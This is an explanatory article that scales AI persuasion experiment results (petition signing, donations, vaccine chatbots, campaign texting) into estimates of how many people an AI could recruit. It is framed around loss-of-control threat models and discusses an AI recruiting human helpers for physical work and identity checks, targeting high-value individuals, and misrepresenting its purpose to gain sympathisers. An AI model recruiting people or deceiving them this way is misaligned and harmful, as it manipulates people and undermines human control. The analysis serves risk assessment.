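# Estimating how many people an AI could recruit from the results of single conversations

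## What does it mean to scale up a persuasion rate?

Research on AI persuasion measures how much contact with an AI system changes what people believe or do. In a typical experiment, several thousand volunteers talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, and the researchers compare their answers or actions with those of similar people who had no such conversation. People who assess the dangers of advanced AI want to know how many people an AI system could recruit to act for it if it held a very large number of conversations, kept them going and adapted them as it went. Multiplying the experimental result by the size of a population gives a simple estimate, but one that rests on many assumptions.

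A recruit is a person who carries out a requested action on behalf of an AI system or its operator. Someone who only comes to agree with the AI is not a recruit. A campaign is a set of conversations that serve the same goal, whether they happen at the same time or over months.

### Why threat models ask about human helpers

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about. Several threat models for advanced AI concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios are hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists persuasion among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. It defines persuasion as the ability to convince others "to take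 certain actions or hold certain beliefs".

The actions matter because software has no body and no legal standing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, an AI working against human interests would have to rely on humans for anything physical, including the industry that supplies its energy and hardware. A human helper could also pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass these checks at the start of 2026.

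AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, already turn to people for ordinary versions of the same reasons. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes agents that ask a person to supply credentials, handle a physical object or accept responsibility for a judgement. RentAHuman, a marketplace for such requests, advertises on its home page that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world". In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks on the site soon after its launch in February 2026 and found that 99 of them, about a third, came in through software interfaces instead of the ordinary web page. They acknowledge that a human may have been behind any of those postings, and the workers were motivated by money (the median offer was $25). The site is therefore evidence that AI agents have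 a way to hire people, but it is little evidence of how many people would do something for an AI that they would otherwise refuse to do.

Much of the research on AI persuasion comes from the study of politics, where the average effect is the right thing to look at. Each vote counts the same, gaining one supporter makes up for losing another, and a shift of one or two points across millions of people can change the result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) could therefore estimate votes gained by multiplying the number of people reached by the average shift in opinion. If a chatbot reached all of the roughly 110,000 active American users of Prolific, a platform that supplies paid survey participants, and moved opinion by 5 percentage points, it would gain about 5,500 net votes.

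Counting recruits is different from measuring an average change in attitude. Ten people who each do something demanding may matter far more than a million who have grown slightly warmer to an idea. Yet ten recruits in a million is an average effect of 0.001 percentage points, which no experiment of practical size could distinguish from zero. It also matters who the ten are. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which covers how a developer might argue that a model is safe, names "targeted high-stakes persuasion" as a capability to rule out. This means getting high-value individuals, such as political leaders or people with access to critical infrastructure, to take extreme actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, influencing the leaders is enough, since they direct everyone else. An average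 across thousands of survey participants contains almost no information about either case.

### Average effects, and what they are measured in

A persuasion experiment randomly assigns participants either to have the persuasive conversation or to be in a control group that does not. The control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the conversation. The average effect is the mean outcome in the conversation group minus the mean outcome in the control group.

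The size of that difference depends partly on what the control group does instead. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people for Google DeepMind. Their control group read information cards that leaned towards one option, so the average effect is how much more a conversation influenced people than slanted reading did. The same conversations might well have shown a larger effect if the control group had read nothing. The studies also measured opinion and action separately. Participants first marked a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and were then asked to act on it in two ways, by making a commitment in principle and by giving money.

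Beliefs rated on a scale and yes-or-no actions are measured in different units. Scale points measure how far the average answer moved. If a hundred people each go from 30 to 43 on a 0 to 100 scale, the average effect is 13 scale points and everybody still disagrees. The average effect is also 13 if thirteen of them jump from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put. Percentage points measure the difference between two shares of people and apply only to yes-or-no outcomes.

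One experiment can yield both an average shift in attitude and a change in the share of people who hold a view, but only the change in share can be used in a head count. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. Support on an index with a five-point scale rose by 0.363 points, about 9% of the scale's range. When the researchers recoded the tuition question as support or no support, the share of supporters rose by about 13 percentage points. Published summaries sometimes mix the two kinds of result. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "pp" for both a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories and a 40-point rise in an error rate, although the first is a change in how strongly people said they believed something.

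Even percentage points leave out one thing, which is how many people were open to persuasion to begin with. Some would have acted without any contact. The persuasion rate, a measure that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News, sets those people aside. Among people who would not have acted otherwise, it is the share who act because of the contact:

persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

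Suppose 33% of the treated group sign up for something, compared with 20% of the control group. The average effect is 13 percentage points. But 20 people in every 100 would have signed up anyway, so the conversation could persuade only the other 80, and it persuaded 13 of them. The persuasion rate is 13/80, or about 16%.

The correction can be much larger than that. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the example of mailers that raise turnout at an election by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treated group received a mailer, and 80% would have voted regardless, then only 2% of the group received a mailer and would not otherwise have voted. The mailers persuaded half of them, which is a persuasion rate of 50%. A small average effect can therefore mean that few people were left to persuade, or that the message worked on few of those who were. As *Learning the Effect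 of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out, we can't tell which from the average alone.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not act without it. They show that the formula gives this probability if the message puts nobody off. Suppose that, in the example, being asked puts off 5 of the 20 people who would have signed anyway. Then 15 of them still sign, and the other 18 signatures must come from the 80 who would not have signed unasked. The true rate is 22.5%, but the formula still gives 16%. Jun and Lee also find that when people choose whether to see the message, the version of the formula that corrects for exposure may not give the rate for any actual population and can exceed 100%.

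The practical danger in scaling up is multiplying a rate by the wrong population. In a population of one million, 13% of everyone is 130,000 people, and 16.25% of the 800,000 who would not have acted is also 130,000. Applying 16.25% to the full million gives 162,500, which overstates the number of recruits by 32,500. The error is smaller for more unusual requests, because fewer people would act on them unprompted. If practically nobody would, the control share is close to zero and the two rates are almost equal. Most of the requests that worry threat modellers are of this kind.

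### The funnel

Persuasion outside the laboratory has at least two steps, which Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller: a person must first receive a message and only then can accept it. A recruitment estimate needs a finer division, because agreeing to do something and doing it are also separate events. The funnel is the sequence of stages from contact to recruit, with the share of people who pass each one:

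recruits = people contacted × share reached × share who converse × share who comply × share who follow through

| Term | Who counts | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | People who actually see the approach | Everyone the campaign tries to contact |
| Share who converse | People who hold a real conversation | Those reached |
| Share who comply | People who agree to the request because of the conversation | Those who converse |
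| Share who follow through | People who carry out the action | Those who agree |

The engagement rate is the share of contacted people who hold a real conversation. It equals the share of contacted people who are reached multiplied by the share of those reached who converse. For example, a hypothetical campaign contacts a million people and reaches half of them. If 2% of those reached hold a real conversation, 10% of those agree to join, and half of those who agree follow through, the campaign ends with 500 recruits.

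Errors in the shares multiply, so if the estimate at each of the four stages is twice the true value, the final estimate is sixteen times too high. Each share also has to come from people who passed the previous stage. People who answer an unsolicited message from a chatbot are an unusual group, perhaps more pliable than average or perhaps just more bored, so a compliance rate measured in another group may not apply to them.

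### A million conversations on paper

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of British participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. The naive way to scale this up takes one line:

1,000,000 × 0.128 = 128,000 extra signers

The calculation sets two stages of the funnel, the share of people reached and the share who converse, to 100%. The 12.8 points then cover compliance and follow-through together, because Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed the petition form. The arithmetic is correct as an estimate of what would happen if a million people went through the same experiment, but it describes a campaign only if five further things are true.

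Scaling up a persuasion rate assumes, first, that everyone contacted will talk to the AI. The study's participants were paid to do so. Outside a survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that exposure or engagement is the main bottleneck. If only one contact in a hundred led to a conversation and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall from 128,000 to 1,280.

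Scaling up a persuasion rate also assumes that everyone resembles a paid participant. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts of chats with Prolific participants to those with people who had clicked on an ad on Meta's platforms. The transcripts suggested that survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people outside the survey.

Scaling up the rate also assumes that it would hold for more demanding requests. Signing took a name, an email address and a few clicks, for causes such as protecting trees. Hackenburg and colleagues say the actions they measured required relatively little effort or sacrifice, and leave open whether the effects would carry over to anything with higher stakes. The 12.8-point result doesn't show how fast the effect shrinks as the requested action becomes expensive, embarrassing or illegal. This is probably the assumption that matters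 most for threat models, since few of them involve collecting signatures.

The assumption that contacts are independent is harder to see in the formula. If each of a million people had a separate 12.8% chance of signing because of the contact, the total would vary little by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.128 × 0.872), or about 334 people. But real contacts are linked, because a news story about the campaign changes everybody's chances on the same day, and people who have had the same odd conversation compare notes. The expected total may stay the same, but the range around it is no longer narrow, and the true result could be far above or below it.

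Finally, the product assumes that nobody intervenes. Platforms close accounts, developers cut off access, and some people approached will tell someone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that an attempt to persuade the wrong person risks leaking part of the plan, and this risk grows with the number of people contacted. If one contact in 10,000 reported the approach, a million contacts would produce about a hundred reports.

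Most of these assumptions, if wrong, make the estimate of 128,000 too high. But it could also be too low, because each participant had only one short conversation, and the AI could not go back to people who hesitated or choose whom it talked to.

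## What does one conversation with an AI change?

The most informative measurements of a single conversation's effects come from two sets of experiments published in 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. One set mostly measured opinions, and the other mostly actions. In both, paid volunteers from Prolific chatted by text with ordinary commercial models, typically for 7 to 14 minutes. The models had instructions to persuade but no special training in persuasion.

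### AI against skilled human persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three of their four experiments measured changes in opinion. Participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was an AI or a person. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

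Each rating was the mean of three answers on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers call the resulting differences percentage points, but they are points on that scale and don't measure how many people changed sides.

The human persuaders ranged widely in skill. The weakest group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. A second group was 87 people who had finished near the top of a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. A third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Forty-three of these debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had had a median of about 10,000 conversations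 in their careers. The best performer in every group except the ordinary workers won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in scale points | AI's lead over them, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved the average answer by about 13 points, and no group of people matched that. Coaching improved the debaters by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

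AI moved opinion roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Being able to hold a million conversations at once, which no fundraising firm could staff, would increase the number of people recruited much more than this advantage.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that kept its messages to about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

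Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. The researchers cannot say why more claims persuade better. Each extra argument may persuade a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about.

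Other evidence on the role of facts is mixed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, surveyed 19,145 people in two experiments. In the earlier one, telling models to rely on information made three of the four slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Averaged over the models, a conversation raised support for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. It raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The study did not measure behaviour, so these figures count people who came to hold a view rather than people who were recruited.

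### A pound to give away

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

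A result in pence, like one in scale points, doesn't measure the share of people persuaded. The researchers also counted donors, and the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Six extra donors per hundred people, each giving at most £1, can explain at most 6 pence of the 14.7-pence difference per person between the AI and the canvassers. The rest must come from larger gifts by people who would also have given something to a canvasser. Larger gifts are as useful as new donors to a campaign that needs money, but they don't increase the number of recruits.

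### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everybody back. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, a median of 10 months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

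People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave away. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up. In the opinion experiments, people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a person, so selective drop-out probably does not explain why the AI's effect on opinions lasted better.

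How much the decay matters depends on the request. If a campaign needs only one immediate act, such as signing a petition, fading enthusiasm matters little because the signature remains. If the act is due next month or has to be repeated, the campaign can't rely on the immediate effect of one conversation. In scenarios where an AI depends on people to run physical infrastructure, it needs people who will keep helping.

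### Signing a real petition

The 12.8-point petition result, which gave the estimate of 128,000 signers per million conversations, comes from the other set of experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues ran these with 14,779 people in September 2025 and March 2026. They assigned each participant one of several real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A model tried to persuade some participants to sign, while the control group again chatted with an AI about something neutral.

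The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two, but the second experiment also used different instructions and replaced two of the eight petitions.

The first experiment also tested whether people would help the organisation behind the petition in other ways. People who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their study bonus, and they were 11.3 percentage points less likely to switch a donation to another charity. They could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The clicking task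 was the only one that required sustained effort, and it gave the weakest result. This fits the expectation that effects shrink as requests become more demanding, although a single tedious task is weak evidence for it.

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions. Seven each used one idea from research on persuasion, such as stirring emotion, making a concrete plan to act, or supplying facts about the issue. The eighth let the model combine all seven ideas. Every set worked, with effects ranging from 16.2 percentage points for facts about the issue to 23.7 for the combination.

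The best instructions produced about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst, so not knowing which technique a campaign would use adds fairly little uncertainty to an estimate of recruitment. Whether the conversation happens at all matters much more. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 chatbot users, found that opportunities to persuade rarely came up naturally.

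### Changed minds and changed behaviour

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first petition experiment had 15 conditions, which paired each of five models with three kinds of conversation. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight sets of instructions in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

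These correlations are very uncertain. With only 15 conditions, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so there could still be a moderate relationship. The eight sets of instructions also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for changes in opinion to predict. And because each data point is a group of people who had the same kind of conversation, the correlations don't rule out that individuals who came round to a cause were more likely to sign.

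The results for factual information are better evidence that the effects on opinion and on signing differ. In the first experiment, models instructed to give facts about the petition issue shifted support for it about three times as far as models with other instructions (0.20 against 0.07 standard deviations), but their effect on signing was about the same (12 percentage points against 13). In the second experiment, the factual approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. The amount that participants said they had learned correlated closely with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but had no detectable relationship with the effect on signing.

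In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues also found that changes in belief did not always come with changes in action. On health questions, the AI instructed to manipulate got more people to switch their preference between two food supplements than the slanted information cards did. But it had no detectable effect on whether they asked to consult an adviser or gave up part of their bonus for a trial pack. On policy questions, conversations made people more willing to sign a petition than the cards did, but not detectably more willing to donate. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants on health and policy, yet they were more likely to commit to acting or paying. This may be because people in different countries differ in how readily they agree to such requests.

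Opinion experiments are therefore a poor proxy for recruitment. Their results are in the wrong unit, scale points, which a conversion factor might fix. But if the kind of conversation that moves opinion furthest is the worst at producing signatures, a test that measures only opinion could also rank two models in the wrong order. A developer who used it to decide which model was the more dangerous recruiter might restrict the wrong one.

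### Sympathisers and opponents

Part of the explanation may be that the conversations change some people's opinions and prompt different people to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern wasn't just due to supporters having no room left to move up the opinion scale.

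Political scientists call the first of these effects persuasion and the second mobilisation. Converting an opponent requires changing their beliefs. A sympathiser already agrees but has never got round to acting, so a prompt and an easy way to act may be enough. A recruiter can therefore succeed without changing anybody's mind, and an experiment that measures opinions would not detect this.

The number of recruits then depends heavily on how many sympathisers there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation adds 20 signers per hundred sympathisers and only 2 per hundred other people. If 60% of the population sympathises, the average effect is

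0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 2 = 12.8 percentage points

which happens to match the first petition experiment. Now take a cause with which only 1% of people sympathise:

0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.18 percentage points

A million conversations would bring in 21,800 signers instead of 128,000, even though the AI is as persuasive as before. The petitions in the experiments were for fairly mainstream causes, such as protecting trees and supporting disabled children, but few people would start out sympathetic to an AI trying to escape human control.

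An important objection to this reasoning is that an AI could lie about its purpose. If it presented a harmful task as help for a popular cause, the relevant sympathisers would be that cause's supporters, and there might be many of them. An estimate should therefore use the share of people who sympathise with the stated purpose of the request. A petition for a real charity doesn't test whether people would keep believing a false purpose as the requests became stranger.

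### Costlier requests

Signing a petition took little effort, and participants donated from small bonuses the researchers had given them. They also knew they were in a study and may have assumed that its requests could not do much harm. An AI could not count on these conditions if it asked a stranger to hand over a password or break the law.

At least one recent trial measured the response to a more demanding request. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of Chinese schoolgirls aged 12 to 15. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at about $48 to $183 a dose. The researchers gave parents in half of the school classes access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, while the other parents received only the usual health information. The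 table shows what the parents did in those two weeks.

| Action | Chatbot group | Usual information | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% | 31.5 |
| Booked or received the vaccine | 7.1% | 1.8% | 5.3 |
| Received the vaccine | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2 |

The effect on consultations, the easiest step, was about 25 times the effect on vaccinations, so using consultations as a stand-in for vaccinations would have overstated the effect by that factor. Supply also limited vaccinations. The vaccine that most parents preferred was scarce, often with a wait of six months or more, so many who wanted it could not have got it within two weeks.

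The parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell by a few points in both groups, to 70.9% with the chatbot and 68.1% without. Most parents were willing from the start, and the chatbot seems to have got some of them to act on that willingness, another example of mobilisation.

The trial did not isolate the effect of one conversation. Parents typically logged in only once, and the median session lasted about three minutes, but coordinators sent them a link to the chatbot every four days. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have increased interest in the vaccine.

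A second vaccine trial was even less like a single conversation. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, a randomized trial with 374 people in Hong Kong, found higher uptake among those whose chatbot could answer their questions, but they used it at four points over three months, and the vaccine was free. Researchers have also begun to study spending. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested AI sales talk in a simulated online shop.

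Vaccinations and purchases take time or money, but they mainly benefit the people who choose them, or their families. A recruit would make a sacrifice for somebody else's purpose, and perhaps risk prosecution. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often one conversation with an AI leads a person to do something risky or illegal, and with good reason. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, inducing real harm in an experiment on people would be unethical, so their own participants risked no more than a bonus of a few dollars.

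## How many people would enter the conversation at all?

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had signed up to take part, usually for money. A campaign outside a survey has to get people to start a conversation before it can persuade them. The few attempts to measure this step, using advertisements and text messages, suggest that roughly one person in a hundred responds.

### Receiving and accepting

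Zaller's two steps are receiving a message and accepting it, and paid experiments measure only the second. Participants are almost certain to receive the message because the conversation is part of the survey they signed up for. These experiments are therefore a good way to compare two models, but they can't show how many people would talk to either.

The two steps can also depend on each other. People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages and tend to be the hardest to persuade. With recruitment, the people most likely to respond might instead be the easiest to recruit. The extra petition signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and they may also be the most likely to answer a message about it. In that case few people would respond, but each conversation would produce more recruits on average than one in a paid experiment.

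### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues tested the first step by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. One advertisement, which offered no payment, cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the user made at least one statement. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents of computing.

A second advertisement offered $1 for talking to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) made two or more statements and another 29 made only one. More than 98% said nothing, even with the offer of payment.

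Chen and colleagues converted the cost per conversation into a cost per vote by dividing it by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained a month later in their first survey experiment.

| Way of starting the conversation | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote gained |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

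Chen and colleagues put conventional campaigning at $100 per vote, which seems to make the chatbot cheaper. That figure depends on a guess about how much weaker a video's effect is outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how the effect of a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip would compare with its effect in the experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used 1%. A video that gained 5 percentage points in the survey would then gain 0.05 points outside it, and at five cents a view, each vote would cost $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

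With the median answer, the video would gain 0.7 points and a vote would cost about $7, roughly a tenth of what it costs with the chatbot. The chatbot's figures assume that it works as well on people who click an advertisement as it did on paid participants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both choices. They did measure the cost per conversation, though on a small scale, but we can't tell from their data which method persuades more cheaply.

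The study also used models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may be more persuasive once a conversation starts, so the calculation is worth repeating with the 12.8-point petition effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their first experiment:

$3.68 / 0.128 = about $29 per extra signature

With the 19.7 points from their second experiment, the cost is about $19. The drop from $74 to $29 comes almost entirely from when the effect is measured, not from better models. The $74 uses an effect measured after a month, while a signature is counted immediately. If Chen and colleagues had used their own immediate effect of about 13 percentage points, they would have got $28.

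The $29 figure depends on the same doubtful assumption about people who click an advertisement. It also depends on counting a conversation in which the user makes a single statement as equal to the petition conversations, which averaged about five turns and seven minutes. And it depends on the price per conversation staying the same as the campaign grows, even though the most willing people would presumably respond first.

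The response rate affects the number of people recruited more than the price does. The measured rate of 0.9% is close to the hypothetical 1% that reduced the estimate from 128,000 signers to 1,280. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They add that even these figures may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

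### Persuasion in ordinary use

An AI that people already use every day doesn't need to advertise. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied this case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, they randomly divided 3,160 of the users into three groups.

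For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

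The researchers chose basic income because it relates to many everyday subjects, such as jobs and money, and because few people have firm views on it. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the group with the hidden instructions. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

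| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in the share who would vote for the chatbot's side, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point result runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert persuasion may have changed no votes. The voting figures come from a later analysis that counted answers to a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes.

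Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions influenced opinion only through those arguments, the effect on people who heard them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the message's weaker effect on those who heard it accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

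That weakness is probably due partly to length. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Time may also matter, since the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice as large, among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and the people in it may have differed in other ways.

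Secrecy gave the chatbot little advantage. Users in the covert group found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely to notice that the AI was trying to persuade them, yet its persuasive effect was ten times as large as in the covert group.

The experiment is good evidence about a company or a model that tries to steer its users without their noticing, but much weaker evidence about an AI that seeks people out and openly asks them for help. Such an AI could raise the subject itself, and once someone agreed to talk, the 21-point result would be the closer comparison. But the participants in that study were also paid to take a survey, so the result doesn't show how many strangers would agree to talk.

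The rarity of openings is also less of an obstacle to a campaign that needs few people. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a hypothetical but not unreasonable number, a subject that came up in 0.5% of them would provide 500,000 openings a day. Persuasion in those conversations would do little to change the average opinion of the service's users, since most of them would never raise the subject.

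### Texting voters in 2026

In 2026, some political campaigns in the United States used AI to hold text conversations with voters, which provides reply rates for people who weren't paid to take part.

Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted voters it had identified as undecided, introducing a virtual assistant and inviting questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

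CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day for the November midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the CBS report's results for one campaign, in which 1.7% of the voters targeted replied and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between 0.17% and 0.34% of everyone targeted. These voters may have paid attention for less than an hour, since there can be gaps between texts.

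A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. He said about 5 to 10% of people respond, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the firm texted many people several times, or if many replies were requests to stop.

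| Approach | Who or what counts as contacted | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 (Chen and colleagues) | 8,253 people who saw it | 73 conversations of two or more statements | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin court election | 1.1 million people texted | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Midterm campaign in the CBS report | Voters targeted | Replies | 1.7% |

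These rates are similar, but they measure different things. A one-word reply counts in Wisconsin but not in the advertising experiment. The texting figures also come from the senders, who have an interest in making the method look good. A reasonable first estimate is that around 1% of people engage with unsolicited contact about politics, and that the share who talk at any length is several times lower.

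The rate could be quite different for other kinds of contact. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. The reply rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could get a stranger's attention. The rate can also fall over time. The head of a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If many AI systems competed for the same people's attention, each would probably get fewer replies than the first ones did.

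None of these campaigns published a controlled test of how the conversations affected votes. Conventional campaign texts seem to have little effect. One study found that political texts can raise turnout, but only slightly (Northeastern University, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*).

### From trial to field

Persuasion researchers have long known that effects tend to shrink outside experiments. The psychologist Carl Hovland was already trying to explain the difference in 1959. In a 2018 review, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. They concluded that, on average, canvassing, calls, mail and advertising have close to no effect on which candidate people choose.

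Kalla and Broockman later found in three field experiments, however, that longer conversations with more listening reduced prejudice. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from this research. General elections are an unusually hard test of persuasion, since voters know which party each candidate belongs to and hear from both sides for months.

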